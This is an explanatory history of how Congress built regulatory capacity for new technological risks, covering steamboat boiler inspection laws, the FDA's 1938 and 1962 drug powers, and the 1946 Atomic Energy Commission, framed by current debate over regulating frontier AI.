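# How Congress has created new agencies for novel technological risks

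## How a federal agency comes into being

A federal agency is a part of the United States government that carries out laws Congress has passed. A regulatory agency writes binding rules for an industry, grants or refuses licenses, inspects, and penalizes violations. Congress has used these agencies to deal with the dangers of steam boilers, medicines, nuclear reactors, aircraft, pollution and household goods. Since 2023, members of Congress have debated whether frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) needs a regulator.

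### Four routes to new regulatory capacity

The most direct route is an organic statute, an act of Congress that establishes an agency and states its powers. Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission this way in 1946. This method is slow, but the agency is hard to abolish because doing so normally takes another act.

A reorganization plan is quicker. The President moves or merges existing offices under authority delegated by Congress, as Richard Nixon did in 1970 to create the Environmental Protection Agency. The plan transfers powers that Congress has already granted but does not create new ones.

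Congress can also give new powers to an existing agency instead of creating a new one. The Food and Drug Administration had existed in some form for decades when Congress put it in charge of reviewing new drugs in 1938.

Lastly, the executive branch can set up a unit on its own, using the authority and money it already has. The Commerce Department did so in 2023 with the US AI Safety Institute, which it renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. Such a unit can publish guidance and test products whose makers cooperate. It can compel people or companies only where existing statutes allow, and the next administration can close it without an act of Congress.

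Congress often takes none of these routes. Kreps (2024), in *Mapping the Regulatory Landscape for New Technologies*, argues that it seldom writes new law for a new technology, partly because it lacks expertise (7 percent of members of the 115th Congress reported a background in science or engineering) and partly because voters rarely name technology among their main concerns. In her view, older statutes can usually be applied instead, as with the Copyright Act of 1976, which has become the framework for disputes over training AI models. She treats the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as the exception, because nuclear weapons had no statutory precedent. Her examples are mostly digital, though, and new law would look less rare in a list that began with drugs, aircraft and pollution.

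### Departments, agencies and commissions

The President nominates the heads of the fifteen cabinet departments, subject to Senate confirmation, and can dismiss them at will. Many regulators are bureaus inside a department, such as the Food and Drug Administration in the Department of Health and Human Services. Executive agencies with a single head, such as the Environmental Protection Agency and NASA, are outside the departments, and their administrators report directly to the President.

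An independent regulatory commission is a multimember body outside the cabinet departments, with staggered terms and usually a limit on how many members may belong to one party. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has five commissioners, who serve five-year terms, and no more than three may share a party. Congress has usually added removal protection, a statutory rule that the President may dismiss a commissioner only for stated causes such as neglect of duty. Presidents and courts have fought over that rule for a century. The argument for a commission is that it is steadier, since one election cannot replace the whole membership, but it also makes decisions more slowly and sometimes deadlocks.

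### From bill to working agency

Any member of the House or Senate can introduce a bill to create an agency. The bill then goes to one or more committees based on their jurisdiction, the subjects on which they control legislation and oversight. A committee may hold hearings, amend the bill and send it to the full chamber, but most bills get no further because the committee does nothing. Bills to create agencies have particular trouble at this stage because new agencies tend to take functions from offices that several committees already oversee, and a chair who agrees to the transfer may lose influence.

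The House and Senate both pass bills by simple majority, but Senate rules let a minority prolong debate until 60 of the 100 senators vote to end it, so a contested bill generally needs support from both parties. The budget procedure that avoids this threshold is poorly suited to regulatory law because it excludes provisions without a real budgetary effect. Both chambers must pass identical text, which the President may then sign or veto. Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

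A new agency may have no money even after Congress creates it. Its organic statute authorizes it to exist and act, but its funding usually comes from separate appropriations acts, which other committees write each year. Opponents who lost the vote on the statute can therefore try to limit the agency's budget, and if it has few staff it will regulate very little, even with broad powers.

### Focusing events and policy windows

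Because a bill can fail at so many stages, political scientists have asked why some pass. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon described three mostly separate streams: problems that officials recognize, proposals that specialists have worked out, and the political mood. A policy window is a short period when a recognized problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide. Advocates who don't have a draft ready when the window opens tend to miss it.

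Kingdon also wrote about focusing events, and Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) defined them precisely enough to study. A focusing event is sudden, visible and harmful, and it draws public and official attention to a problem. In Birkland's account, such events are also fairly rare, and the public and policymakers learn of them at about the same time, which gives officials little chance to manage the news. How much such events explain the creation of agencies is contested.

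### Steamboat boilers, 1816–1860

The steamboat trade was the first private industry whose safety Congress regulated closely. The standard account is the historian John G. Burke's 1966 article "Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power". Mashaw (2008) later re-examined the administrative records in *Administration and "The Democracy"*.

High-pressure steamboat boilers often burst. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) cites an estimate that the explosions killed some 3,270 people between 1816 and 1848. Factories and locomotives also ran on steam, but no single explosion in either killed as many people as the worst steamboat explosions. The paper quotes the historian Louis Hunter, who thought "the shock of individual disasters" moved legislators much more than any calculation of relative risk.

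Steamboat disasters took years to produce legislation. In 1824 the *Aetna* exploded in New York harbor and killed 13 people. A bill got out of committee but failed because Congress was busy with other business. In 1830 an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* killed about 60 people near Memphis. The House responded by asking the Treasury Secretary to investigate, and he paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to run experiments. Historians consider this the first federal research grant. The Institute's team blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved a popular theory that water in the boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen and the hydrogen exploded.

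A House committee drafted an inspection bill in 1832 but doubted in its report that Congress knew enough to regulate boat construction, and nothing came of the bill. When President Andrew Jackson asked for legislation the next year, senators disputed whether the Naval Affairs or the Judiciary Committee should handle the subject, and Naval Affairs' bill failed on the floor. Several states passed laws, starting with Alabama in 1826, but as Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* notes, these covered only travel within each state and had almost no effect.

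In Mashaw's reading, lawmakers hesitated mostly because they did not know what would work. He finds little evidence in the record for Burke's view that it took the explosions to overcome a conviction that the federal government could not restrain private property. Opponents did complain of interference, but the 1832 committee's doubts were mainly practical, and there was little constitutional argument when the major bills passed.

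By early 1838 the Senate had passed a steamboat safety bill at President Martin Van Buren's urging. The House acted only after the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati in April, killing 151 people. This is close to a textbook policy window, because the problem was familiar, a bill was moving and the President supported it before the disaster made action urgent.

The *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* of July 7, 1838 added new duties to a 1793 licensing law for coastal vessels instead of creating an agency, much the economical method Kreps describes. To renew a license, an owner needed a certificate for the hull every year and for the boilers every six months. The owner asked a federal district judge to name a competent inspector, then paid that inspector five dollars per inspection. Congress set no test for a sound boiler. It otherwise relied on deterrence: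 a $500 fine for running without a license, up to ten years' hard labor for crew whose negligence killed someone, and a presumption of negligence in any lawsuit over an explosion.

In 1848 Edmund Burke, the Commissioner of Patents, reported to the Senate on why the scheme had failed. Judges often lived far from the ports and did not know the applicants. Hardly anyone understood both hulls and boilers. Inspectors competed for fees, and captains, who traveled through many districts, could choose the most lenient inspector. Juries would not convict engineers of manslaughter for ordinary carelessness. In ten years federal attorneys brought only eighteen prosecutions and won nine, and six of the nine convicted defendants had their penalties reduced or canceled. Congress had also ordered crews to open the safety valve whenever a boat stopped, which in some conditions could apparently set off an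 explosion.

Edmund Burke wanted licensed engineers and stronger civil liability. Congress adopted the first suggestion and largely substituted an inspectorate for the second. Disaster again preceded the vote, with the encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852* listing seven explosions and more than 700 deaths in the previous eight months. That death toll deserves some caution because the yearly rates in Langlois and colleagues' study work out to about 238 explosion deaths on the western rivers for all of 1852. The larger number would require very heavy losses elsewhere or a looser definition.

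Under the act of August 30, 1852, the President appointed nine supervising inspectors with the Senate's consent. They met at least once a year as a board to make rules. Below them, each of 25 customs districts had two local inspectors, one for hulls and one for boilers. The design answered the failures of 1838 almost point by point:

- Inspectors drew a fixed salary, from $200 a year in Vermont to $2,000 in New York and New Orleans, and owners' fees went to the Treasury.
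- Every year they filled each boiler with water under pressure. A high-pressure boiler had to withstand one and a half times its permitted working pressure, which for a new boiler of standard size could not exceed 110 pounds per square inch.
- Engineers and pilots needed a one-year license, which the local inspectors could revoke for negligence.
- An owner whose boat failed could not try another district until he had fixed the defects. He could appeal to the supervising inspector, and the local board had to put its reasons in writing.

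The board began work within two months and had rules in force before the act took full effect. In March 1853 newspapers reported what was apparently the first disciplinary case. Inspectors at Cincinnati had briefly suspended pilots for not sounding their bells and whistles often enough in fog before a collision.

Mashaw sees this board as an ancestor of the independent commission. It had several members, regulated a single industry, and made rules, issued licenses and heard cases. Although it sat inside the Treasury, the Secretary could not write its rules. But the President could presumably dismiss its members at will, and the board depended on the Treasury for money. Congress had given it no funds for experiments, so in 1858 it had to ask the Secretary to pay for tests of fire-retardant materials. He agreed, and the tests showed that the paints on sale did not work.

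Official figures show that deaths on the western rivers fell from 1,571 in the five years before the 1852 act to 315 in the five years after. Mashaw warns that the earlier number came from newspapers, which in the late 1850s reported nearly twice as many deaths as the inspectors did. But half the earlier number is about 785, still two and a half times the later total, and deaths fell while traffic was growing.

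Langlois and colleagues adjusted for that growth. A simple average of their yearly rates gives about 0.105 explosion deaths per million person-miles for 1848–1852 and 0.019 for 1853–1857, though the rate climbed back to roughly 0.04 by the end of the decade. They also found that steamboats had been getting safer all along. Explosions per million person-miles had dropped from 0.080 in 1825 to under 0.006 in 1851, as builders improved their boilers and added pumps that kept water flowing while a boat sat at the dock. The useful comparison is therefore with the rate that this trend would have produced anyway:

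| Year | Explosions per million person-miles, projected from the earlier trend | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1853 | 0.0095 | 0.0022 |
| 1856 | 0.0064 | 0.0013 |
| 1860 | 0.0037 | 0.0022 |

In the regressions by Langlois and colleagues, the 1838 act never had a statistically significant effect, and the 1852 act did. The timing is uncertain, however, because the study has only 36 yearly observations, better pumps and gauges spread in the years just before 1852, and a break placed at 1854 or 1856 is also significant, though less strongly. Langlois and colleagues suggest that federal research on boilers may have saved more lives than regulation, but their model includes no measure of research, so this is conjecture. Inspection most likely sped up an improvement already under way.

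The opportunity for further legislation soon passed. The 1852 system did not cover ferries, tugs and freight boats, and the board almost immediately asked Congress to include them. In 1856 the board spent a whole meeting in Washington pressing for its own 28-section bill, and the committees reported favorably. By 1860 the House had passed some of the board's proposals, but the Senate never took them up.

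## The Food and Drug Administration after sulfanilamide and thalidomide

Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its two main powers over medicines after the sulfanilamide and thalidomide disasters. From 1938 a company had to show that a new drug was safe before selling it, and from 1962 it also had to show that the drug worked. Both laws strengthened an existing agency instead of creating a new one. The FDA already had inspectors, chemists and decades of experience in court, and its officials had been asking for more authority before each disaster.

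### The 1906 act and its gaps

Public alarm had also preceded the first general federal law on medicines, the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906. Several earlier bills had failed because food producers, federal chemists and reform groups wanted different things from such a law. *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform* (Law and Libecap, 2006) finds that Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* and magazine exposés in 1905 and 1906 made a coalition possible. Congress gave enforcement to the Bureau of Chemistry, an existing office in the Department of Agriculture. The bureau's regulatory branch became a separate body in 1927 and took the name Food and Drug Administration in 1930.

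The 1906 act prohibited interstate trade in adulterated or misbranded food and drugs. The government could prosecute a seller or ask a court to seize the goods only after they were on the market, and it had to prove the violation. Companies did not have to test their products for safety or get permission to sell them.

The act was weak even against false labels. In 1911 the Supreme Court held that misbranding did not include false claims about what a medicine could cure. Congress responded in 1912 by banning "false and fraudulent" claims, which meant prosecutors had to prove that the seller intended to deceive. The maker of Banbar, a weed extract sold as a diabetes treatment, was acquitted under that rule. The act did not cover advertising. *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug* (Junod, 2018) describes how the owner of Crazy Water Crystals, a laxative salt,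 kept his label legal and made his medical claims on the radio.

Even a mass poisoning did not necessarily change these rules. In 1930 thousands of Americans developed paralysis after drinking "jake", a high-alcohol ginger extract that people bought to get around Prohibition. Two partners in a Boston firm received fines and probation for illegal alcohol distribution and false labels, and one later went to prison. A victims' association claimed 30,000 members but failed to win federal compensation. According to *Worms and Germs, Drink and Dementia*, policy did not change, and neighbors and even some victims blamed the victims' irresponsibility.

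### The bill that stalled

Walter Campbell, the head of the FDA, and Rexford Tugwell, the new Assistant Secretary of Agriculture, began the effort to replace the 1906 act early in 1933. According to Junod, Tugwell sent back a routine letter about lead arsenate on fruit, and at the meeting that followed, Campbell explained everything else that was wrong with the law. Tugwell obtained President Franklin Roosevelt's approval for a new bill.

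Cavers, who helped draft the food and drug bill, later wrote the fullest account of its history, *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*. He admits to being "a biased judge", but he traces the bill vote by vote. The drafters kept the FDA as a policing agency that acted against violations after they occurred, and did not propose a general licensing system. Cavers thought Congress would never have accepted one, and he doubted that anyone could yet solve its scientific and administrative problems.

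The chairmen of both Agriculture Committees said they could not consider the draft. It went instead to Senator Royal Copeland of New York, a physician on the Commerce Committee, who introduced it in June 1933 without having read all of it. It then spent five years in Congress, for several reasons:

- Almost every congressional district had food or drug businesses, so the sponsors could not build a majority from places the bill would not affect.
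- Publishers feared for their advertising revenue. Few newspapers covered the bill, and Cavers found only one front-page story in the *New York Times*, about a disturbance in the Senate galleries.
- Makers of packaged medicines objected to "multiple seizures", the FDA's practice of seizing a product in many court districts at once. In 1935 the Senate voted 44 to 29 to restrict it.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which already policed advertising, lobbied to keep the FDA out of that field. In June 1936 the House voted 190 to 70 against a compromise that would have given the FDA control of health-related advertising, and the bill died for that Congress.
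- Apple growers wanted courts to be able to overrule the government's limits on pesticide residue.

Roosevelt sent Congress one message supporting the bill but never made it a priority. The FDA could not legally spend money on lobbying, so it assembled an exhibit of dangerous and worthless products that it had little or no power to stop. *Part II*, a chapter of the FDA's official history, lists among these products an eyelash dye that blinded a woman and a radium tonic that slowly killed its users. A reporter called the exhibit the "American Chamber of Horrors". Women's organizations gave the bill most of its public support, while Consumers Research, the most militant consumer group, attacked it as too weak.

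### Elixir Sulfanilamide, autumn 1937

Sulfanilamide was a new and effective treatment for streptococcal infections, and patients had taken it safely as tablets and powder. In June 1937, a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers in the South wanted a liquid. The company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* (Akst, 2013) gives the formula as 10 percent sulfanilamide, 72 percent diethylene glycol and 16 percent water, with raspberry flavoring.

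The company's laboratory checked the mixture for appearance, flavor and fragrance. Nobody tested it on animals or looked up the published studies that had linked the solvent to kidney damage, and the law required neither step. In early September Massengill began shipping 240 gallons around the country as "Elixir Sulfanilamide".

*Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes how the deaths came to light and how the product was recalled. On October 11, doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, reported deaths to the American Medical Association, whose laboratory identified the poison and issued a public warning. The FDA heard about the deaths three days later from a New York physician. Massengill had already sent telegrams asking for the product back without saying that it was dangerous, so the FDA made the company send a second, stronger set.

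Nearly all of the agency's 239 field inspectors and chemists then searched for the bottles. They read thousands of sales slips and questioned the company's 200 salesmen, one of whom talked only after Texas authorities jailed him. Some doctors denied having prescribed the drug. In South Carolina, an inspector found a bottle on a grave, where the dead man's family had left it by custom. The searchers recovered all but about six gallons.

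Akst counts 71 adults and 34 children among the dead. Junod gives 107 deaths, and other accounts vary slightly. Victims were typically ill and in great pain for one to three weeks as their kidneys failed.

The FDA had seized the product as misbranded because an elixir was supposed to contain alcohol and this one had none. Government lawyers made 25 seizures on that ground. Ballentine writes that if Massengill had called the product a "solution", the FDA would have had no legal authority to recover it. Campbell complained publicly that he had to proceed on "a technical and trivial charge of misbranding". The agency also relied on making many seizures of a misbranded product at once, a practice the Senate had voted to restrict two years earlier. That restriction had an exception for imminent danger to health, but the Secretary of Agriculture would first have had to prove the danger to a court.

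The company's fines totaled $26,000, the most under the 1906 act but less than $250 for each death. One case, which the government reported as *Adulteration and misbranding of Elixir Sulfanilamide*, ended in a guilty plea and a $9,300 fine. The owner, Samuel Massengill, said he did not feel "any responsibility on our part", and Watkins killed himself.

### What the 1938 act required before sale

The pending bill would have made it easier to seize the elixir, because it covered drugs that were dangerous when used as directed. But Cavers thought the deaths might well have happened anyway, since the bill did not require companies to test drugs before selling them. Copeland therefore introduced a separate measure on new drugs within weeks. The Senate passed it without debate in May 1938. Representative Virgil Chapman of Kentucky had written a fuller version, which a House committee added to the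 main bill. Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on June 25, 1938.

The new section introduced premarket approval for drugs in general, which bars the sale of a product until a regulator has reviewed evidence about it. (Congress had required licenses for makers of vaccines and antitoxins since 1902.) The requirement applied to any drug that qualified experts did not generally recognize as safe for the uses on its label. Before shipping such a drug across state lines, the company had to file an application with its safety tests, ingredients, manufacturing methods and proposed labeling. The government could reject the application if the tests were inadequate or showed that the drug was unsafe. If the government did nothing, the application took effect after 60 days, though officials could extend this period to 180 days.

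The 1938 act required the company to produce evidence before anyone was hurt, whereas under the 1906 act the government had to produce it afterwards. The steamboat laws had also required a check before operation, but an inspector examined each boiler himself. With drugs, the manufacturer did the testing and the FDA judged the results. Some later proposals would apply this arrangement to frontier AI.

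The act also brought cosmetics and medical devices under federal control, authorized factory inspections and let the FDA seek injunctions. The FDA had wanted authority over advertising too, but Congress strengthened the FTC's authority over it instead, in a separate law in March 1938, five months after the elixir deaths.

### How far the elixir caused the law

The usual explanation for new regulation is that a disaster outrages the public, which then forces politicians to act. Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, note that this "tragedy narrative" has become a commonplace among scholars. The competing capture theory holds that industries obtain regulation for their own benefit.

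Daniel Carpenter challenged the simple version in *Reputation and Power* (2010), his history of the FDA. As a former FDA employee summarizes his argument in Asterisk, the elixir at first received limited news coverage because most of the victims were Black men. Public sympathy grew after a report written partly by the Department of Agriculture drew attention to the death of a young white girl. The FDA and its allies in Congress had wanted more power for years, and they presented the deaths as proof that the law was inadequate. The successful recall also showed Congress that the agency could be trusted with more authority. The Reason Foundation's *The Conquering Bureaucracy* treats the same book as a record of bureaucrats exploiting opportunities to expand their influence.

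Other evidence supports part of this. Campbell used his statement during the crisis to argue for the bill as well as to issue a warning. Ruth Lamb, the FDA's education officer, had written a book named after the Chamber of Horrors and sold the film rights. According to her papers, when the bill seemed to be stalling in the Senate, a rumor spread that Shirley Temple might play a child killed by the elixir. Lamb hinted that someone had planted the story to pressure senators. Junod, who found the papers, does not vouch for it.

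Officials could influence which victims people remembered, but Congress needed little prompting to take an interest in the deaths. Newspapers and radio stations had carried warnings in October, and by November 18 both chambers had asked the US Secretary of Agriculture for an account of the deaths (*Elixir Sulfanilamide—Massengill*, 1938).

It is less clear whether the main bill would have passed without the elixir deaths. Junod doubts that anyone can know, but says the deaths pushed it through. Cavers thought some new law had been likely all along and the real fight was over its strength. His chronology also shows that opposition continued after the disaster. In spring 1938 the apple growers persuaded a House committee to add a clause letting any of more than 80 federal district courts block an FDA regulation. The Secretary of Agriculture said he would rather keep the 1906 law than accept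 the clause, and a conference committee did not soften it until June.

The elixir's effect on the content of the law is much clearer. In 1933, drafters had dismissed general licensing as impractical, but five years later Congress adopted a form of it for new drugs with almost no debate. The elixir made the new-drug section possible and probably sped up passage of the rest of the law.

*Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* argues that Congress hastily committed drug development to animal tests, which predict human reactions poorly. But the 1938 law required adequate tests by all reasonably applicable methods, so much of the commitment to animal tests came from how the FDA and companies applied it. A simple animal test would also have revealed that the elixir was poisonous.

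### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

The next expansion of the FDA's authority began with an inquiry into drug prices. In December 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee opened hearings on the drug industry in his antitrust subcommittee. Witnesses described high markups, and some doctors testified that companies were selling drugs with little proof that they worked. Kefauver's 1961 bill would have required companies to prove that their drugs were effective and limited drug patents to bring in competitors and lower prices. The FDA had helped draft reform legislation, but by the summer of 1962 the legislation was in trouble in Congress.

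Meanwhile Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, had been reviewing the William S. Merrell Company's September 1960 application to sell thalidomide in the United States. Thalidomide was a sedative, on sale in West Germany since 1957 and widely used elsewhere, including for nausea in pregnancy. As a young pharmacologist in Chicago, Kelsey had helped research the elixir's solvent.

Under the 1938 act the application would take effect automatically unless the FDA objected in time. Kelsey replied that the safety data were incomplete, and each time Merrell submitted more, the review period started again. After British doctors reported nerve damage in patients, she also asked whether the drug was safe during pregnancy. Merrell complained repeatedly to her superiors. In November 1961 the German manufacturer withdrew thalidomide because doctors had linked it to severe limb defects in babies,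 and Merrell abandoned its application the following March.

Thalidomide is usually estimated to have harmed about 10,000 children worldwide. The FDA counted 17 in the United States. Some of their mothers had received the drug from American doctors, because Merrell had given samples to more than a thousand doctors in what it called clinical trials. The law then placed few limits on such trials.

Most Americans first heard of Kelsey in July 1962, when Morton Mintz reported in the *Washington Post* that she had kept thalidomide off the U.S. market. Kefauver's subcommittee staff had leaked him the story to rescue the bill, according to Asterisk's account of Carpenter's book. President John F. Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal in August, and Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments in October.

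The amendments required "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from adequate and well-controlled studies, and this requirement also applied to drugs the FDA had cleared since 1938. They ended automatic clearance, so companies had to wait for the FDA's approval. They also gave the agency authority over clinical trials and generally required that patients in those trials consent. The final law left out Kefauver's proposed patent limits.

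The effectiveness rule did not match the thalidomide disaster very well. Thalidomide worked as a sedative, so a test of effectiveness would not have excluded it, and the 1938 safety rule had already kept it from general sale. Thalidomide did expose loose control of trials and a review deadline that could have cleared the drug under a less stubborn reviewer. The effectiveness rule came from Kefauver's hearings, and it passed because it was already in the bill when thalidomide made the bill popular.

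The late publicity helps explain why a largely averted disaster could have this effect. Unlike the focusing events Birkland described, this one gave officials time to manage the news, because the FDA and Kefauver's staff knew months before most voters did and the staff could choose when to publicize it. Photographs from Europe showed Americans what they had nearly allowed, and nobody could blame the victims as people had blamed the jake drinkers. Kelsey's success also made it easier to argue for giving her agency more power. After a failure, Congress might have asked whether the FDA could use the authority it already had.

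Britain, where many of the affected children were born, had no comparable system of drug review. *Phenylbutazone (Bute, PBZ, EPZ)* describes how the country responded by creating a Committee on the Safety of Drugs and a "yellow card" system for doctors to report adverse reactions.

### The complaint about drug lag

Critics of the 1962 amendments argue that the law kept useful drugs from patients. By the 1970s, doctors and economists were writing about a "drug lag", in which new medicines reached Europe before the United States. A patient who dies waiting for a drug is much less visible than one killed by a drug, so a regulator has more reason to fear approving a bad drug than delaying a good one.

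The economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known evidence in 1973. He found that the number of drugs with new active ingredients had fallen from about 40 a year before the amendments to about 16 a year through 1970. He found little sign that the new rules had reduced the share of ineffective drugs, and concluded that the rules cost patients more than they saved.

The fall in the number of new drugs after 1962 is ambiguous, because the requirement to show effectiveness was meant to keep some products off the market. The number had also begun to fall before 1962. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which did not require evidence of effectiveness until 1971. Companies in Britain also got fewer new drugs for their research spending, but the decline was smaller. The American rules therefore probably explain only part of the fall.

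Defenders reply that the market had not sorted good drugs from bad. The FDA used the amendments to remove ineffective medicines it had previously cleared. A 1977 article on the Cato Institute's website notes that manufacturers made broader claims and disclosed fewer hazards in Latin America, where the rules were looser, than in the United States. The Asterisk reviewer adds that the FDA's demand for randomized trials spread a better way to test whether treatments work.

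The same reviewer accepts, with qualifications, that long reviews delayed treatments and that strict standards made drug development more expensive. In the 1980s AIDS and cancer patients pressed the FDA for earlier access, and it allowed more use of experimental drugs and accepted evidence that could be gathered faster. The delays were also partly due to a shortage of staff, and in 1992 Congress let the agency charge companies for reviewing their applications, which paid for more reviewers. The reviewer says that the lag has since disappeared and that the FDA has recently been the fastest drug regulator in the world. The fees raised a new suspicion that the agency depended on the companies it regulated, which grew in 2004, when the FDA was slow to act on evidence that the painkiller Vioxx caused heart attacks.

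## The Atomic Energy Commission, 1946

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in August 1946, a year after American bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Steamboats and medicines had killed people through accident and carelessness in private trade, whereas the government had used the atomic bomb to kill people deliberately. No private atomic industry existed yet. Radiation accidents killed two physicists at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, in September 1945 and May 1946, but the first atomic energy bill reached the Senate before either man died.

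### A wartime program in need of an owner

The Army built the atomic bomb through the Manhattan Engineer District, which General Leslie Groves ran from 1942. At the end of the war the district held reactors, uranium plants, laboratories and company towns, all on wartime authority. Very few members of Congress had known about it. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* (2004), a study of how Congress oversaw atomic energy, describes how officials hid the money in the budgets of several agencies. Only the chairmen of the Appropriations and Military Affairs committees in each chamber ruled on the funding requests.

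On September 6, 1945, Senator Brien McMahon, a first-term Democrat from Connecticut, introduced a short bill to create a board of executive officials, which attracted little notice. The same day, Arthur Vandenberg, a Michigan Republican, proposed a joint committee of both chambers to study atomic energy. The Senate agreed without debate. The House never acted, because the administration's allies there wanted to keep the subject in existing committees, which Democrats controlled.

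### The May-Johnson bill

The War Department's lawyers had already drafted a bill for the Interim Committee, a wartime group that advised on the bomb. On October 3, President Harry Truman urged Congress to pass it. Representative Andrew May of Kentucky and Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado sponsored the bill.

The May-Johnson bill would have put a part-time commission in charge of all atomic materials and research, with a powerful administrator running the program day to day. Serving military officers could have been commissioners. The President could have dismissed the administrator and commissioners only on narrow grounds. According to the American Physical Society, anyone who broke the secrecy rules would have faced up to ten years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

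Groves testified for the bill along with Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had led the government's wartime research. They argued that only a commission with sweeping powers could prevent misuse. *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the program, notes that Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer also found the bill acceptable, despite some misgivings. Many of their colleagues at the Chicago and Oak Ridge laboratories did not.

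These scientists mostly objected to the Army's influence and to the secrecy, which they thought would cripple ordinary physics. According to the Nuclear Museum, the Chicago group recruited Edward Levi, a law professor, who argued that the government should not decide by law how research is best done. Time's *THE ATOMIC AGE* reported that some scientists talked of breaking Army security rules to force a showdown. The House Military Affairs Committee received a flood of their protests and began revising the bill. The scientists also founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists, whose Washington office had one secretary. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* lists the League of Women Voters, the Congress of Industrial Organizations and the Farm Bureau among their allies.

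Senators and the White House helped the scientists stop the bill, though the scientists usually get the credit. Several senators refused to let it go to the Military Affairs Committee because that would imply that atomic energy was only a weapon, and the dispute over jurisdiction gave opponents time to organize. The White House also had second thoughts once it saw how little control the President would have over the commissioners. Truman privately withdrew his support shortly after the House committee approved the bill in November.

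Kingdon argues that when a policy window opens, whoever has a proposal ready has an advantage. The War Department had a proposal within weeks of Hiroshima but still lost, because the proposal depended on passing Congress before anyone else had thought about the subject.

### McMahon's bill and the Canadian spy case

On October 22 the Senate settled its dispute by creating an 11-member Special Committee on Atomic Energy. The committee could report legislation, which was unusual for a temporary committee. Vandenberg had argued that a small group would work faster and that the military would be more willing to trust it with secrets. McMahon became chairman after May-Johnson supporters failed to have the post assigned by seniority.

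Hearings began in late November, and on December 20 McMahon introduced a new bill. It called for full-time commissioners whom the President could dismiss, gave the armed forces no guaranteed role, and promised free circulation of basic scientific information. Groves considered it too weak on security, according to the Y-12 National Security Complex, the federal weapons plant at Oak Ridge. In February 1946 Truman called domestic legislation "a matter of urgency" in *Letter to Senator McMahon Concerning a Bill*. He also wanted a commission that could carry out any international agreement on atomic energy at once.

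That month the public learned that Canada had uncovered a Soviet spy ring. Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk, had left the Soviet embassy in Ottawa the previous September with documents that exposed it. One of the ring's sources, the British physicist Alan Nunn May, had worked on the Canadian part of the atomic program and had given the Soviets small samples of uranium. The news helped critics who had called McMahon's bill too trusting.

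In March the special committee adopted an amendment by Vandenberg over McMahon's objection. The amendment created a military board that could review any matter it considered relevant to national defense and appeal to the President. Supporters of civilian control protested that the board could review practically everything the commission would do. Vandenberg then narrowed the board's scope to military applications, and the committee approved the amended bill unanimously in April. The committee also replaced the information section's promise to spread knowledge with a system for controlling it.

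The spy case probably determined how strict the secrecy rules would be. Whether it led to the military board is less clear, because the War Department wanted a formal role anyway and many House members agreed.

The Senate passed the bill on June 1. In the House, members worried that the commission would shut private business out of atomic patents and that it could not keep secrets. Representative Clare Boothe Luce of Connecticut described colleagues as "torn between a distaste for the vast dictatorial domestic powers" in the bill and fear of what might happen without it. On July 20 the House rejected a motion to send the bill back to its Military Affairs Committee, then passed it by more than three to one. A conference committee removed most of the House's substantive amendments, and Truman signed the act on August 1.

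| | May-Johnson bill, October 1945 | McMahon bill, December 1945 | Act of August 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioners | Part-time, officers eligible | Full-time civilians | Five full-time civilians |
| Dismissal by the President | On narrow grounds | Allowed | For inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance |
| Armed forces | Could hold seats | No guaranteed role | Liaison committee with a route of appeal |
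| Secrecy | Up to 10 years in prison | Free circulation of basic science | Up to 20 years, or life or death for intent to injure the United States |

The scientists secured civilian control but not the looser secrecy rules they wanted. The Atomic Energy Act allowed execution for secrecy violations, a harsher penalty than the ten-year sentences they had objected to in the May-Johnson bill.

### What the 1946 act set up

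Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the President appointed the commission's five members with the Senate's consent. The first terms all expired after two years, and later terms were staggered and lasted five years. Truman had disliked the limits on dismissal in the May-Johnson bill, but the final law also protected members from removal, as Congress commonly did for independent commissions. The President also appointed a general manager, who ran the staff.

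The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 does not explicitly require commissioners to be civilians. However, older statutes generally barred active military officers from civil posts, and Congress waived those statutes for only one job at the commission, director of the Division of Military Application, which it reserved for a member of the armed forces.

The commission had to consult the Military Liaison Committee, made up of Army and Navy representatives, on military applications and keep it fully informed. If the committee thought a decision harmed the armed services, it could complain to the Secretary of War or the Secretary of the Navy, either of whom could take the matter to the President for a final decision. In the early years the commission kept the bombs. From the Eisenhower administration onward the military took custody of nearly all of them, according to The President and the Bomb's *US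 Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, though it still needed presidential authority to use them.

The government's monopoly rested on several rules:

- The commission owned all "fissionable material", chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium. Anyone who held some had to give up title in return for compensation.
- It also owned every plant that could make such material, apart from research facilities too small to supply a bomb in a reasonable time. Contractors could run the plants but not own them.
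- Nobody could transfer or export mined uranium or thorium without a license, except in unimportant quantities.
- The commission could build weapons only with the President's express consent, which he had to renew at least once a year.

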